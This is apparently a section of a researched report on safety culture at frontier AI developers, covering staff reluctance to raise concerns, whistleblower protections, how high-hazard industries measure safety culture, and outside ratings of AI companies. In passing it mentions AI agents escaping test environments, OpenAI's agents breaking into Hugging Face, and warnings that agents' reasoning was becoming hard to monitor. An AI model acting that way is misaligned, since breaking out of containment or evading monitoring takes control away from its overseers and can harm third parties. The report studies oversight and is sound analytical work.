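Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a survey sponsored by Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm that pitches technology startups to journalists. In the survey, 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 percent named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent named fear of losing equity.

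The question, as Mousicos describes it, covers much more than safety. An employee who didn't mention that a sales chatbot gets prices wrong would count towards the 82 percent, as would one who kept quiet about a model that could help someone build a weapon. So would anyone who held back once but spoke up every other time.

The 82 percent figure is not unusually high. In 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising, and 85 percent of them had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. That sample was also small, but it suggests that most people in most jobs would say yes to a question like this.

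The headline figures come without the number of respondents, how the agency found them, or who employed them. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to shopping apps, and the second group is far larger. The poll therefore can't show what share of staff at frontier AI developers keep quiet, whether they do so more than other workers, or whether their silence has hidden any serious danger.

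Movchan's own conduct is another reason for caution. PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) reports that the agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 publicists who had emailed reporters on behalf of its clients did not exist. The founder called this a temporary measure that began a few months earlier, when the agency bought ready-made email accounts, but Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) found that journalists had pitches from 2025 in their inboxes. A firm that sells press coverage benefits from a striking number, so readers should want to see the survey's questionnaire and raw counts before they rely on it, although none of this proves the survey is flawed.

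A more relevant survey, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), is asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops them from speaking up. Coventry University helped develop it, and the university's ethics board approved the questions. It includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, so the responses should come from staff at these companies. But AIWI is an advocacy group and staff choose whether to take part, so the results will not give a reliable percentage either.

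### What speaking up can cost at an AI developer

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and said the equity at stake was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from their promises. According to The Information, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate.

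These terms affected former employees, who could otherwise speak most freely because they no longer feared dismissal. They also make the public record from before mid-2024 harder to interpret, because former employees who said nothing may have been content or protecting their savings.

Confidentiality duties are a more lasting obstacle. An employee who sees an AI agent escape from a test can hardly describe it to an outsider without revealing how the company's systems work. Some of this secrecy is a safety measure, because a detailed account of weak security would help a thief. So staff can face two conflicting safety rules, one that protects sensitive information and another that lets outsiders check the company's work.

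The most disputed case of this kind is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the independent organisation the company brought in to examine it.

On October 8, they published their accounts and a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI had dismissed him the week before over how he communicated with METR. The company told him this only verbally, without saying what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.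 Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), their letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes".

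Critics were unconvinced. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation from the company, Common Dreams reported.

Outsiders can't determine who is right, because OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled. It may have good reasons for withholding this, such as protecting the researchers' privacy or sensitive material. All three could have broken a rule and also been unpopular for raising concerns. If so, the important question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee who had raised no concerns but did the same thing.

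The effect on their former colleagues depends more on what those colleagues can see than on what actually happened. Wang thought the message to them was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". That is one side's interpretation, but staff who don't know exactly what is forbidden will probably also avoid things that are allowed. OpenAI has promised to forgive honest mistakes, as a just culture would, but staff will find that promise hard to rely on while they don't know which mistake it did not forgive. A finding by someone both sides trust would help. The US nuclear regulator ordered something similar in the 1990s, when it made the owner of the Millstone power plant accept outside oversight of how it treated staff who raised concerns.

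### Reporting channels and their gaps

Staff can most easily report a concern inside the company. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* found in 2025 that five of the six developers it examined did not publish their whistleblowing policies, so the public and job applicants could not assess them. OpenAI has since expanded its policy, after AIWI sent it detailed criticism of the earlier version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

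A thorough policy can still send reports to the wrong people. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before Anthropic released its own policy, pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. A lawyer in that position may investigate honestly, but an employee can't know that when deciding whether to report.

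California's SB 53 provides the most specific legal protection, prohibiting frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the act. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that these employees can sue the company, whereas only the state attorney general can enforce the rest of the act. Companies must also tell them about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report. Perhaps more important, once an employee has shown that a violation is more likely than not, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

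The law has large gaps, however. It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many ordinary engineers and all contractors. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or to private organisations such as METR.

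The three dismissed researchers worked on safety, so they may well count as covered employees under SB 53. If Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him for the warnings he gave inside the company, he might have a claim, as long as those warnings concerned a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would probably not help him if OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR.

European law protects more people. Since August 2026, the EU's general rules on whistleblowers have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They cover contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and an employer who punishes someone who has made a report has to prove that the report was not the reason. They also protect going public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, so the rules don't cover a practice that is dangerous but legal.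 Most frontier research takes place in the United States, and a researcher dismissed there would struggle to use European employment protections.

A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category is the most important because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in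 November.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. The worry is legitimate, but supporters of these laws can answer that a report to a government agency doesn't have to become public.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has taken a more direct approach by publicly asking people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. This makes it easier for staff to find someone who wants to listen, which helps counter the belief that speaking up is useless. It does less to reduce the risk of speaking up, because confidentiality is weak protection when only a few people knew about the problem.

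### Speaking up together

Staff can reduce the risk of speaking up by doing it in a group, because a company can't easily fire hundreds of researchers whom its rivals want to hire. The best-known early attempt, the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, was much smaller, with thirteen signatories who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which is decent evidence that staff needed the protections they were asking for.

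The July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development attracted a hundred times as many signatures as the 2024 letter, but signing it carried much less risk. It was addressed to the US government, whereas the 2024 letter made demands of the signers' own employers. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among the signers. An Anthropic employee needs very little courage to sign a letter that the chief executive has also signed.

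The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which became public in September 2026, is closer to the older letter. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that it wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Two people told the reporters that some staff joked about losing count of the open letters they had signed, so another statement of concern would probably add little. A group that tracked particular commitments and objected when a company broke one would be more useful. However, its members would need to know what had happened inside the company, and they would face the same confidentiality duties as everyone else.

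*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a stronger measure, in which researchers pledge to walk out only if a set condition is met, so nobody gives up a job for a protest that fails. But its list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the American developers, and the paper asks whether Chinese researchers would be less willing or able to join. If they can't, Western staff may refuse too, for the same reason their employers give for not slowing down alone.

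### Leaving or staying

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. Others think these staff should stay. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the coalition, acknowledged that staff might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

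The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. The organisation then loses the people who would have complained most effectively. This is the main argument for worried staff to stay at an AI developer. If the most worried member of a launch review resigns, the company will choose the replacement, and may well choose someone less worried. The person who resigned will also have to learn about the next test result from outside the company.

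But Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff should object loudly inside their companies and sometimes quit in public. He thinks this pressure has achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because many staff want to do the right thing and partly because executives fear losing talent. On this view, a few resignations make the objections of everyone who stays more credible. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic seems to have worked this way, since it prompted colleagues who had shared their views only in private chats to state them publicly while keeping their jobs.

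The argument for staying is weakest when staff have no real chance to change anything, a problem David Robinson complained of at OpenAI. Such employees do little to improve safety, and their good reputations may help the company recruit others. Staff also have strong financial reasons to believe they do more good by staying, especially if their shares have not yet vested.

Whether concerned staff should leave depends largely on their job. Someone who trains more capable models speeds up the race by staying, so they have a strong reason to leave if they think it is too fast. Someone who runs containment tests may be preventing accidents that a replacement would miss. They could reasonably decide in advance what would make them leave, such as managers overruling a serious test result twice without giving a reason, and tell a colleague. Otherwise, they could easily come to accept a series of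 disappointments, each slightly worse than the last, much as NASA's engineers accepted the damage to the seals.

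## How do high-hazard industries measure safety culture, and do the scores predict accidents?

High-hazard industries measure safety culture mainly by surveying their staff. More thorough assessments add interviews, observation, company documents and records of what people do. Organisations with better survey scores tend to have somewhat fewer injuries and operating problems over the following year. There is very little evidence that the scores predict rare disasters, and at least two organisations had reassuring results shortly before a serious accident.

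### Staff questionnaires

In the first safety climate survey, in 1980, Dov Zohar put 40 statements to 400 workers in 20 Israeli factories. The statements covered eight subjects, including managers' attitudes to safety, whether working safely helped people get promoted, and how the required pace of work affected safety. Safety inspectors' rankings of the factories broadly agreed with the workers' scores.

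The Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50) is modern and widely used. Researchers have translated it into multiple languages, according to Strauch (2015) in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* It has 50 statements and a four-point scale with no neutral option. One statement is that managers encourage people to follow safety rules even when the schedule is tight. Another is that managers look the other way when someone is careless, and agreeing with it lowers the score, so a person who agrees with everything doesn't get a perfect result. Prevent's *Survey on safety culture*, from Sweden, includes the statement "I have enough time to work safely", which an AI developer could use unchanged.

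Strictly speaking, these questionnaires measure safety climate, though many researchers call the result safety culture.

The subject of a survey statement affects how useful the answers are. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed plant staff on a seven-point scale. Statements about management's commitment to safety averaged 5.07, while statements about people's own duties, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54. Answers about personal duties were the least related to how well a plant performed, because nearly everyone approves of their own attitude.

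Beus, Payne and colleagues examined 29 safety climate questionnaires in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010) and found that many included questions about how risky the job was. Roofers get hurt more often than accountants whatever their managers do, so these questions make a survey look better at predicting injuries without measuring the climate any better. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it treated staff's fear of its models as a sign that its managers neglect safety.

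### Interviews, documents and behaviour

Unlike a questionnaire, an interview lets the assessor follow up an answer by asking for evidence. If someone says the company learns from its mistakes, the interviewer can ask them to describe the last time it did. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, publishes an interview tool for inspectors that covers topics such as management's commitment to safety. The tool describes what inspectors might find, but ICAO tells them not to expect an exact match, so the result depends partly on their judgement.

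Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration in which questionnaires and interviews gave different results. Rolfsen concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough. A follow-up a year later found that the administration had worked hard on improvements, but that this work suffered from the same organisational weaknesses it was supposed to fix. This suggests that an accurate assessment does not help much if the organisation manages change badly.

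Observers can learn still more by staying longer. Strauch describes a researcher, Walker, who worked on and off as a temporary employee of a grain company over two years. At monthly safety meetings, workers either ignored the company's safety specialist or openly challenged him. They had seen the company apply its rules inconsistently, and resisted what they regarded as an intrusion. They would probably have been more polite in front of a visiting inspector. But few companies would accept a two-year assessment, and one observer sees only part of an organisation.

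Document review is much cheaper. Assessors read audit reports, meeting minutes, maintenance records and past accident reports to find out what the organisation decided and whether it carried out its decisions. The main weakness is that an organisation can have good documents and still work unsafely. Strauch gives the example of a large ship that hit a highway bridge in the United States. The company had exceeded the regulations in several ways, audits of the ship's safety system had found only minor faults, and company staff believed the crew had good safety habits. Investigators found that the crew's behaviour did not match this belief. Ratings of AI developers have the same weakness when they rely on published policies.

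Behavioural signs are harder to fake than opinions. If managers say safety comes first but repairs to safety equipment are months overdue, the overdue repairs are better evidence of their priorities. The number of safety reports per worker is also useful, but a high number may mean that workers are more honest about problems, as in Edmondson's hospital study.

It also matters where staff send their reports. Morrow and colleagues counted the safety allegations that staff made directly to the US nuclear regulator, which ranged from 1 to 66 per site in 2010. Sites had more allegations when staff thought their colleagues were less inclined to question things and report problems. The researchers suggest that people go to the regulator when they have lost confidence in the plant's own procedures. If so, many internal reports may be a good sign, while many complaints to outsiders are probably a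 bad one.

### Turning individual answers into a group score

Researchers usually average individual answers to get a group's score. But the average describes a shared climate only if the members of the group broadly agree. Researchers can check this with an agreement index called r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²_E

Here s² is the variance of the group's answers, which measures how spread out they are, and σ²_E is the variance that random answers would have. If people picked each point on a five-point scale equally often, their average would be 3. The squared distances of the five points from 3 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, so σ²_E is 2. r_wg is 1 if everybody gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are as spread out as random ones. Many researchers treat the average as a group score only if r_wg is at least 0.7, but this cutoff is only a convention.

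Suppose two teams at a chemical plant rate the statement "safety comes before production here". In a maintenance team of ten, three people answer 3, six answer 4 and one answers 5. Their average is 3.8 and the variance is 0.4, so r_wg is 0.8. A larger control-room team also averages 3.8, but many of its members answer 5 and several answer 1 or 2. The variance is 1.8, so r_wg is 0.1.

Only the maintenance team has a shared climate. The control room staff disagree, which their average doesn't show, and managers should find out why. Perhaps the night shift has a supervisor who tells people to ignore alarms, in which case those who answered 1 know something important that the others don't.

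The index can also overstate agreement, because people rarely use the bottom of the scale. If everyone chose at random between 3, 4 and 5, the variance would be about 0.67 and r_wg would also be about 0.67, which is almost enough to pass the usual test. According to Strauch, some critics doubt that averages are meaningful at all, because the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be the same size as the step from "neutral" to "agree".

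Morrow and colleagues used a related method, which compares differences between plants with differences among people at the same plant. Their published figures imply that only about 6 percent of the variation in individual scores came from differences between plants. The plant averages were still fairly stable because each drew on about 46 people. But one employee's opinion is very weak evidence about the plant, and the same is presumably true at an AI developer.

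### Do the scores predict injuries?

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, found that workplaces with a better safety climate have fewer injuries. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation here means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries, and values further from zero mean a stronger link.

Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found a correlation of −0.22 between safety climate and accidents in 25 studies that used accidents from before the survey. In six studies that used accidents from after the survey, the correlation was about −0.33, though Morrow and colleagues give it as 0.35, without the minus sign. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 in six studies that measured climate for whole groups.

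In 2010, Beus and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had underestimated the importance of whether injuries came before or after the survey. If injuries came first, the correlation may show only that people give their employer a lower score after watching a colleague get hurt. Beus and colleagues therefore analysed the two orders separately, using group scores. Safety climate scores predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, and injuries predicted later scores with a correlation of −0.29. The difference is too small to say which effect is stronger. Each probably influences the other, and a company with low scores and many injuries can't tell from one survey which came first.

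A correlation of −0.24 is useful for research but weak for judging a particular team. Suppose a company ranks 100 teams by safety climate. If the scores were unrelated to injuries, about 25 of the 50 teams with the worst scores would also be in the worse half for injuries. With this correlation, about 29 would be, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve.

Survey scores also predicted injuries less well in studies that counted injuries over a longer period. This may be because a new manager or a change in equipment can make an old survey out of date. AI developers change faster than most factories, so their survey results may go out of date sooner.

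Staff's view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries. Its correlation with later injuries was −0.30, and it was the only subject for which Beus and colleagues were somewhat confident that the link would hold across workplaces. This fits Zohar's argument that workers learn how high a priority safety really is by watching their managers.

Companies may not need a questionnaire specific to their industry. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) compared general questionnaires with industry-specific ones. The general ones were no better at predicting accidents and injuries, but were better at predicting other adverse events. AI developers could therefore start with an existing general questionnaire, which would also let them compare their results with other industries.

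These studies don't show that raising the score would reduce injuries. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* reports on manufacturing workers who filled in a survey at the start of a safety programme and again a year later. The size of the change in their scores did not necessarily match the change in how safely they worked. Steijn (2024) goes further and says there is still no definitive scientific answer on whether safety culture and safety performance are related at all. That seems too pessimistic about correlation, which three meta-analyses found, but reasonable about causation.

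### The nuclear study

The study by Morrow and colleagues is more relevant to AI developers than most of this research, because it covers a high-hazard industry and includes problems with the technology as well as injuries to workers. The researchers, who worked for the US nuclear regulator and an industry body, used 2,876 responses from 63 sites, or 97 percent of US nuclear power plants. Staff answered in the summer of 2010. The researchers then compared each site's average with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011, including these seven:

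| Measure of plant performance | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
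| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one as strong. Across the 11 measures, six correlations were significant in 2010 and seven in 2011. Chance would normally make about one of these 22 correlations significant, so the survey was clearly measuring something related to how well the plants ran.

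The strength of any one of these links is less certain. With only 63 sites, the true correlation for emergency shutdowns, measured at −0.37, could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to −0.57. Some of the changes between 2010 and 2011 are therefore probably noise.

The 2011 correlations are also weaker evidence of prediction than they look. A plant with old equipment or poor managers in 2010 probably still had them in 2011, and its staff would have known about these problems when they answered the survey. To show that the survey adds information, researchers would have to test whether it predicts problems better than the plant's own record does. Morrow and colleagues did not report such a test.

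Of the 11 measures, only the staff accident rate was not significantly related to the overall survey score in either year, although it is one of the most common measures of safety in other research. Morrow and colleagues thought it might be less relevant to a plant's safety culture than the other measures.

### The blowout on Snorre Alpha

The best-known case against safety culture surveys comes from Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. Its staff took a safety culture survey in 2003. On November 28, 2004, the operator, Statoil (now Equinor), lost control of a damaged well while workers were pulling out a length of pipe. The company found that pulling the pipe had sucked gas from the reservoir into the well (Equinor, 2005). The gas escaped through worn pipe to the seabed.

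Gas surrounded the platform but did not catch fire (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). Most of the staff left by helicopter, and about 35 stayed to regain control. To do so, they had to break several safety regulations, for example by restoring the main power. They eventually stopped the flow by pumping in heavy drilling mud.

Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the 2003 survey, which had looked favourable, with two investigations of the blowout. According to Strauch's summary, staff had said before the accident that people followed procedures and reported incidents, but the evidence afterwards showed that they did so much less than the answers suggested. A causal analysis that Equinor published in November 2005 found that the organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions, and had not understood risky operations well enough.

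A survey can measure what staff think of their workplace, but even honest answers won't reveal problems that all of them have overlooked. Where normalization of deviance has set in, as at NASA, people will sincerely say that they follow the rules. They will probably also agree with one another, so a high r_wg (a measure of agreement within a group) would not rule out the problem.

A smaller Dutch case resembles Snorre Alpha. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, surveyed a military helicopter squadron in September 2013. Respondents picked the description that best fitted their workplace from each set of five, shown in random order. Each description represented a step on a ladder from "pathological", where people care mainly about not getting caught, to "generative", where safety is part of everything they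 do. In the set about authority, 87 percent chose the generative description, which was that every employee could make their own safety judgements and act on them.

A few weeks later, one of the squadron's crews hit a light post with their aircraft's rotor blades while parking. The crew had used the freedom that the survey counted as a strength when they judged the space they were offered too small, chose another and carried on without a ground guide. The co-pilot saw the post but did not mention it, because it seemed far enough away.

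Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that if the survey had any predictive value, it was in the inverse of its findings, with good scores predicting accidents. One accident and 31 respondents are much too little evidence for that. Showing it would require comparing squadrons to see whether those with poor scores had fewer accidents, which the study didn't do. The investigators also examined a single crew on a bad day, while the survey covered the squadron in general.

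Snorre Alpha has the same limitation, because nobody knows how many platforms had similar survey results and no blowout. Investigators also look for weaknesses because they know an accident has happened, and they usually find some. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that blaming an accident on culture can end the search for causes too early, so an investigation is an imperfect check on a survey. Still, both cases show that a favourable score can't rule out serious weaknesses, which is very important if a company wants to use its score to reassure a regulator.

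### Why disasters are harder to predict than injuries

Even if poor safety culture greatly increased the risk of a disaster, researchers would struggle to prove it because disasters are so rare. Suppose an industry has 100 plants. Half have a good safety culture and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster each year, while the other half have a poor culture and three times the risk. The industry would average one disaster every ten years. After 30 years there might have been three, all at plants with a poor culture. But even if culture made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance that all three disasters happened at those plants.

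A survey would also be of limited use for deciding which plants to shut down, because in a typical year none of the 50 plants with a poor culture would have a disaster. The score could still help a regulator choose where to send inspectors, since an inspection costs much less than a shutdown.

Researchers therefore study more frequent events that might come before a disaster, such as the emergency shutdowns in the nuclear study. This is sensible, but it assumes that minor and major events have the same causes. That assumption is often wrong for injuries to individual workers. Handrails and safety boots prevent falls and crushed toes, but do nothing about pressure in a tank. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery. An independent panel later found that, before the explosion, BP had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that the risk of such accidents was under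 control.

This problem is harder for AI developers because the disasters their safety frameworks describe have never happened, so nobody can test whether a survey score predicts them. Developers could test whether the score predicts agents escaping from their test environments, skipped evaluations or late responses to alerts. A link would be useful, but developers would still have to argue separately that these events are connected to the risk of a catastrophe.

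### When scores carry rewards

Rewards can make safety figures look better without making the work safer. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. A bonus for a month without injuries also gives a team a reason to hide them. Underreporting may distort the research too. If staff at the worst workplaces hide the most injuries, the true link between climate and injuries is stronger than the studies suggest.

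There is less direct evidence about rewards for survey scores, but they could inflate the scores. Suppose the chemical plant offers a bonus to every team that averages at least 4. The maintenance team averages 3.8, so it would qualify if two of the three people who answered 3 answered 4 instead. They could do this without outright lying, since the difference between 3 and 4 is a matter of opinion. The agreement index would also rise, from 0.8 to about 0.9, so the usual check would make the inflated score look more trustworthy.

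Managers can raise a survey score without asking anyone to change an answer, by holding the survey in a quiet month or just after a popular safety event. Behavioural measures can be manipulated too. A target for reports per worker will lead to many reports about minor hazards such as loose carpet, and a manager with too many overdue repairs can move the deadlines.

A pass mark creates many of the same incentives as a bonus, and it has little scientific basis. Morrow and colleagues note that no established score separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, a guide for the US offshore industry, advises companies to aim for continual progress rather than settle for an acceptable level. A company can reward staff for reporting problems, a practice covered by one statement in the nuclear survey, and keep the survey score out of managers'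 pay. Staff then have less reason to inflate their answers, though they may still do so if they doubt the survey is anonymous.

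## What has been measured at AI developers so far?

Nobody has published a measure of how staff at a frontier AI developer, taken as a group, see their company's safety rules. Researchers have scored the companies' policies, and a nonprofit grades the companies twice a year. The EU has described a healthy risk culture, and outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has surveyed its staff, but on other subjects.

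### Scores for published frameworks

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers with 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the criteria are about culture:

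- A framework scores well on "tone from the top" if its language makes clear that the company is strongly committed to managing the risks of its models.
- It scores well on risk culture if it commits the company to building one, or includes components such as risk training and safety drills.
- It scores well on speaking up if it has clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees report non-compliance.

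Each score is one of seven values. A framework gets 0 percent if it doesn't mention the subject, 10 percent if it only acknowledges it and 25 percent if it covers it partially with few details. It gets 50 percent for decent information with important gaps, 75 percent for substantial detail, 90 percent for comprehensive detail and 100 percent for meeting the highest possible standard. Saying that a company "will" do something earns a higher score than saying that it "may".

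Eight of the twelve developers, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent, for regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers describe early warning signs. Anthropic scored 50 percent for mandatory information security training. xAI also scored 50 percent, partly for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. On speaking up, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent, while seven developers scored 10 percent or lower. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

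All these scores rate what companies publish, not what they do. A company could raise its risk culture score from 0 to 50 percent by adding a paragraph about training it already provides, and one with excellent habits would score 0 if it had never written them down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report although it had promised in its framework to share test results. They answer that companies ought to publish these commitments, so a low score is still a criticism. That is a good answer for a promise to pause development, which outsiders need to know about in advance, but it is less convincing for culture, because a company can't create a culture by promising one.

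The researchers also read only one document per company. OpenAI scored 25 percent on speaking up because its framework didn't promise to protect staff from retaliation, although the AI Whistleblower Initiative has since praised the company's separate policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its policy replaced in February 2026.

Culture has little weight in the overall scores, in which Anthropic leads with 34 percent and OpenAI follows with 33. The three culture criteria make up a tenth of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total, so a developer that scored zero on all three would lose at most 2.5 percentage points.

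### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July and graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Four indicators cover governance: the company's structure and mandate, whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy, the quality of that policy, and its reporting culture and past treatment of whistleblowers.

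Seven outside reviewers read the evidence, and each gave a company one overall grade for governance. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the average grade. A C could therefore mean a good policy with a bad record, or the reverse, and readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also sent the companies 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, but the other four companies did not. The answers fill some gaps in the public record, but they are the companies' own accounts, and the institute did not survey their staff.

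Meta's case shows that the Index can take conduct into account. The company's written whistleblowing policy did reasonably well, but the institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. However, reviewers mostly learn about such conduct after somebody has gone public, so a company that frightened all its staff into silence might appear to have a good record.

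The two sets of results are very different for some companies:

| Developer | Tone from the top (SaferAI) | Risk culture (SaferAI) | Speaking up (SaferAI) | Governance grade (AI Safety Index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | B |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | C− |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | D+ |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | F |

xAI has the second-best culture scores of all twelve developers in SaferAI's evaluation and a failing grade for governance in the Index. Its framework promises to protect whistleblowers, whereas the institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. The governance grade covers more than culture and uses later evidence, so both results could be fair. But anyone who had seen only the first would have a much better opinion of xAI's culture than the rest of the evidence supports.

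eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the Index's scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The institute's own views about AI also affect the overall grades. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised, though neither is part of the governance grade. A more serious problem for anyone using the governance grade today is that the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

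### The EU's description of a healthy risk culture

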